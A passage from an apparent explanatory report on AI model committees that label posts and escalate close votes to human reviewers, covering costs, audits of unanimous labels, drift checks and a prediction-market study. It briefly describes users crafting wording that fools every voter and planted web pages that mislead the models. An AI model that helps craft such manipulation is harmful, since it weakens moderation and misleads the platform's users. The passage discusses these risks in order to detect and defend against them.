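The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to the fact that both experts' and models' confidence was informative, and that they found different pairs hard. But the Llama 2 models are old, and the researchers did not choose the pairs based on a committee's uncertainty. On escalated items, people and models may find the same cases hard. In Bondi and colleagues' study, participants were right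 on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong. The platform should therefore fit the weights using escalated posts.

### Too few reviewers

Suppose the platform receives 10,000 posts a day and its staff can review 500. It can escalate only 5% of posts, whatever threshold it calculates from the costs. The correlated committee splits 5–4, the closest possible vote, on about 1,400 posts a day, so the staff can review only about a third of those.

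The table shows how many wrong labels the platform accepts each day if it escalates the closest votes first.

| Reviews a day | Accepted errors, independent | Selective risk | Accepted errors, correlation 0.39 | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 9.9% | 2,630 | 26.3% |
| 500 | 840 | 8.8% | 2,400 | 25.2% |
| 1,400 | 570 | 6.6% | 1,970 | 22.9% |
| 2,860 | 220 | 3.1% | 1,390 | 19.5% |

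With the correlated committee, the 500 escalated posts include about 234 wrong labels. If reviewers are wrong on 22% of escalated posts, 110 of the 500 will still have a wrong label after review.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* shows that when reviews are scarce, the platform should use them on the posts with the largest expected saving, which may not be those with the lowest confidence. Suppose again that a missed violation costs $100 and a wrongful ban costs $20, and that reviewers are wrong 3% of the time. Reviewing a 7–2 vote for "allowed" then saves about $26 on average, while reviewing a 5–4 vote for a ban saves about $2.50.

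The same calculation shows what more staff would be worth. If either mistake costs $100, each additional review of a 5–4 vote saves about $39 if reviewers are wrong 3% of the time, or about $20 if they are wrong 22% of the time.

### Auditing accepted answers

If reviewers see only escalated posts, the platform never learns which accepted labels were wrong. All 500 reviews would go to 5–4 votes, so reviewers would not see the correlated committee's roughly 400 unanimous mistakes a day, or any increase in them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that must learn from such incomplete feedback, where labels also arrive late because items wait in the reviewers' queue.

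To find these mistakes, the platform can set aside some reviews for a random sample of accepted posts. Suppose it sets aside 50 reviews a day for the 3,590 unanimous posts. At an error rate of 11.1%, reviewers would find five or six mistakes a day. They would have found about 23 by reviewing 50 posts with 5–4 votes instead, so the platform accepts about 18 more wrong labels a day in exchange for information about the unanimous posts.

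Suppose some users discover a wording that fools all nine voters and add 200 rule-breaking posts a day. The error rate of unanimous labels rises to 15.8%, so the 350 posts audited each week would contain about 55 mistakes instead of 39. If the platform investigates whenever the weekly count reaches 50, it has about an 80% chance of noticing the change in the first week and about a 4% chance of a false alarm in a normal week.

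These figures assume that the auditors are always right. Their mistakes matter most when the committee is very accurate. The independent committee's unanimous labels are wrong only 0.05% of the time, so auditors checking 50 of them a day would find a real mistake about once every 40 days. If the auditors were wrong on 3% of posts, they would also report one or two false mistakes a day.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, people who re-examined cases where both models disagreed with the original human label sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. A second reviewer should therefore check every mistake that an audit reports.

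If the platform combines audits and escalations to estimate its overall error rate, it also has to weight the results, because each audited unanimous post represents about 72 posts and each escalated 5–4 post represents about three.

### When a threshold becomes out of date

A threshold that was right when the platform fitted it can become wrong later. The table lists common causes and a check for each.

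| Change | Check |
|---|---|
| A provider replaces or updates a model | Run the new version on a fixed set of labelled posts before using it, and compare the reliability tables |
| The mix of posts changes | Compare each day's topics and vote counts with those in the calibration set |
| Authors learn what the committee approves | Audit a random sample of accepted posts |
| The platform changes its rules | Have reviewers relabel part of the calibration set under the new rules |

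The platform can compare its daily vote counts with the expected counts without labelling any posts. If it expects 3,590 unanimous votes a day and posts are independent, chance alone will rarely move the number by more than about 100. A fall to 3,200 would therefore suggest that the posts or the voters have changed, though only labelled posts can show whether accuracy has changed too.

Vote counts are a poor defence against authors who adapt, because a post that fools every voter gets the same unanimous vote as an easy one. Kota describes a similar risk for prediction markets, where someone could plant false web pages for the models to find. If the pages fooled two of the three models, the split vote would send the question to a person, but if they fooled all three, the system might accept the wrong answer.

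### A prediction-market example

Kota also scored each market question by taking the three models' average stated confidence and adding one point if their vote was unanimous. Accepting the highest-scoring half of the questions would have given 97.5% accuracy, and accepting the top three-quarters would have given 90.1%.

Stated confidence was useful only when the models agreed. Unanimous answers were right 97.9% of the time when average confidence was above the median and 75.4% when it was below. For split votes, accuracy was about 57% above the median and 58% below it.

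Accepting only unanimous answers with high confidence sends 626 questions to human arbitrators. The models' majority was right on 69.5% of these, so escalation improves accuracy only if the arbitrators do better than that. Kota did not measure the arbitrators' accuracy. The table shows what overall accuracy would be at different levels of arbitrator accuracy, assuming arbitrators are equally accurate on all escalated questions.

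| Arbitrators' accuracy | Accept all unanimous answers | Accept only confident unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| 90% | 88.6% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 99.0% |

If arbitrators are right 70% of the time, the stricter rule is worse, because the models were right on 75.4% of the questions it takes away from them. Limited capacity would also remove most of the benefit. If arbitrators could take only 5% of the questions (59), they would see about 25 of the 203 wrong answers.

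Unanimity was also less reliable on some topics. The models split on only 10 of the 50 questions about companies, but the majority was wrong on 21. At least 11 of the 40 unanimous answers, more than a quarter, were therefore wrong.

Some unanimous mistakes came from the search results, which all three models shared. For example, none of the ten sources for one question mentioned that Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, so all three models wrongly answered "no". An arbitrator who read only those ten sources would probably make the same mistake, so arbitrators should do their own searches. Kota also suggests letting models answer that the evidence is insufficient, which could send some of these questions to a person.

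The trial used questions that real markets had already settled, and Kota judged the escalation rules on the same questions used to find the median confidence. The 1,189 questions came from 703 markets, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,189 unrelated questions would. The text calls one of the models GPT-5 Nano, but the results tables list GPT-4o. An operator could not be sure which model the confidence cut-off was for, and would need to fit it again before reusing it.
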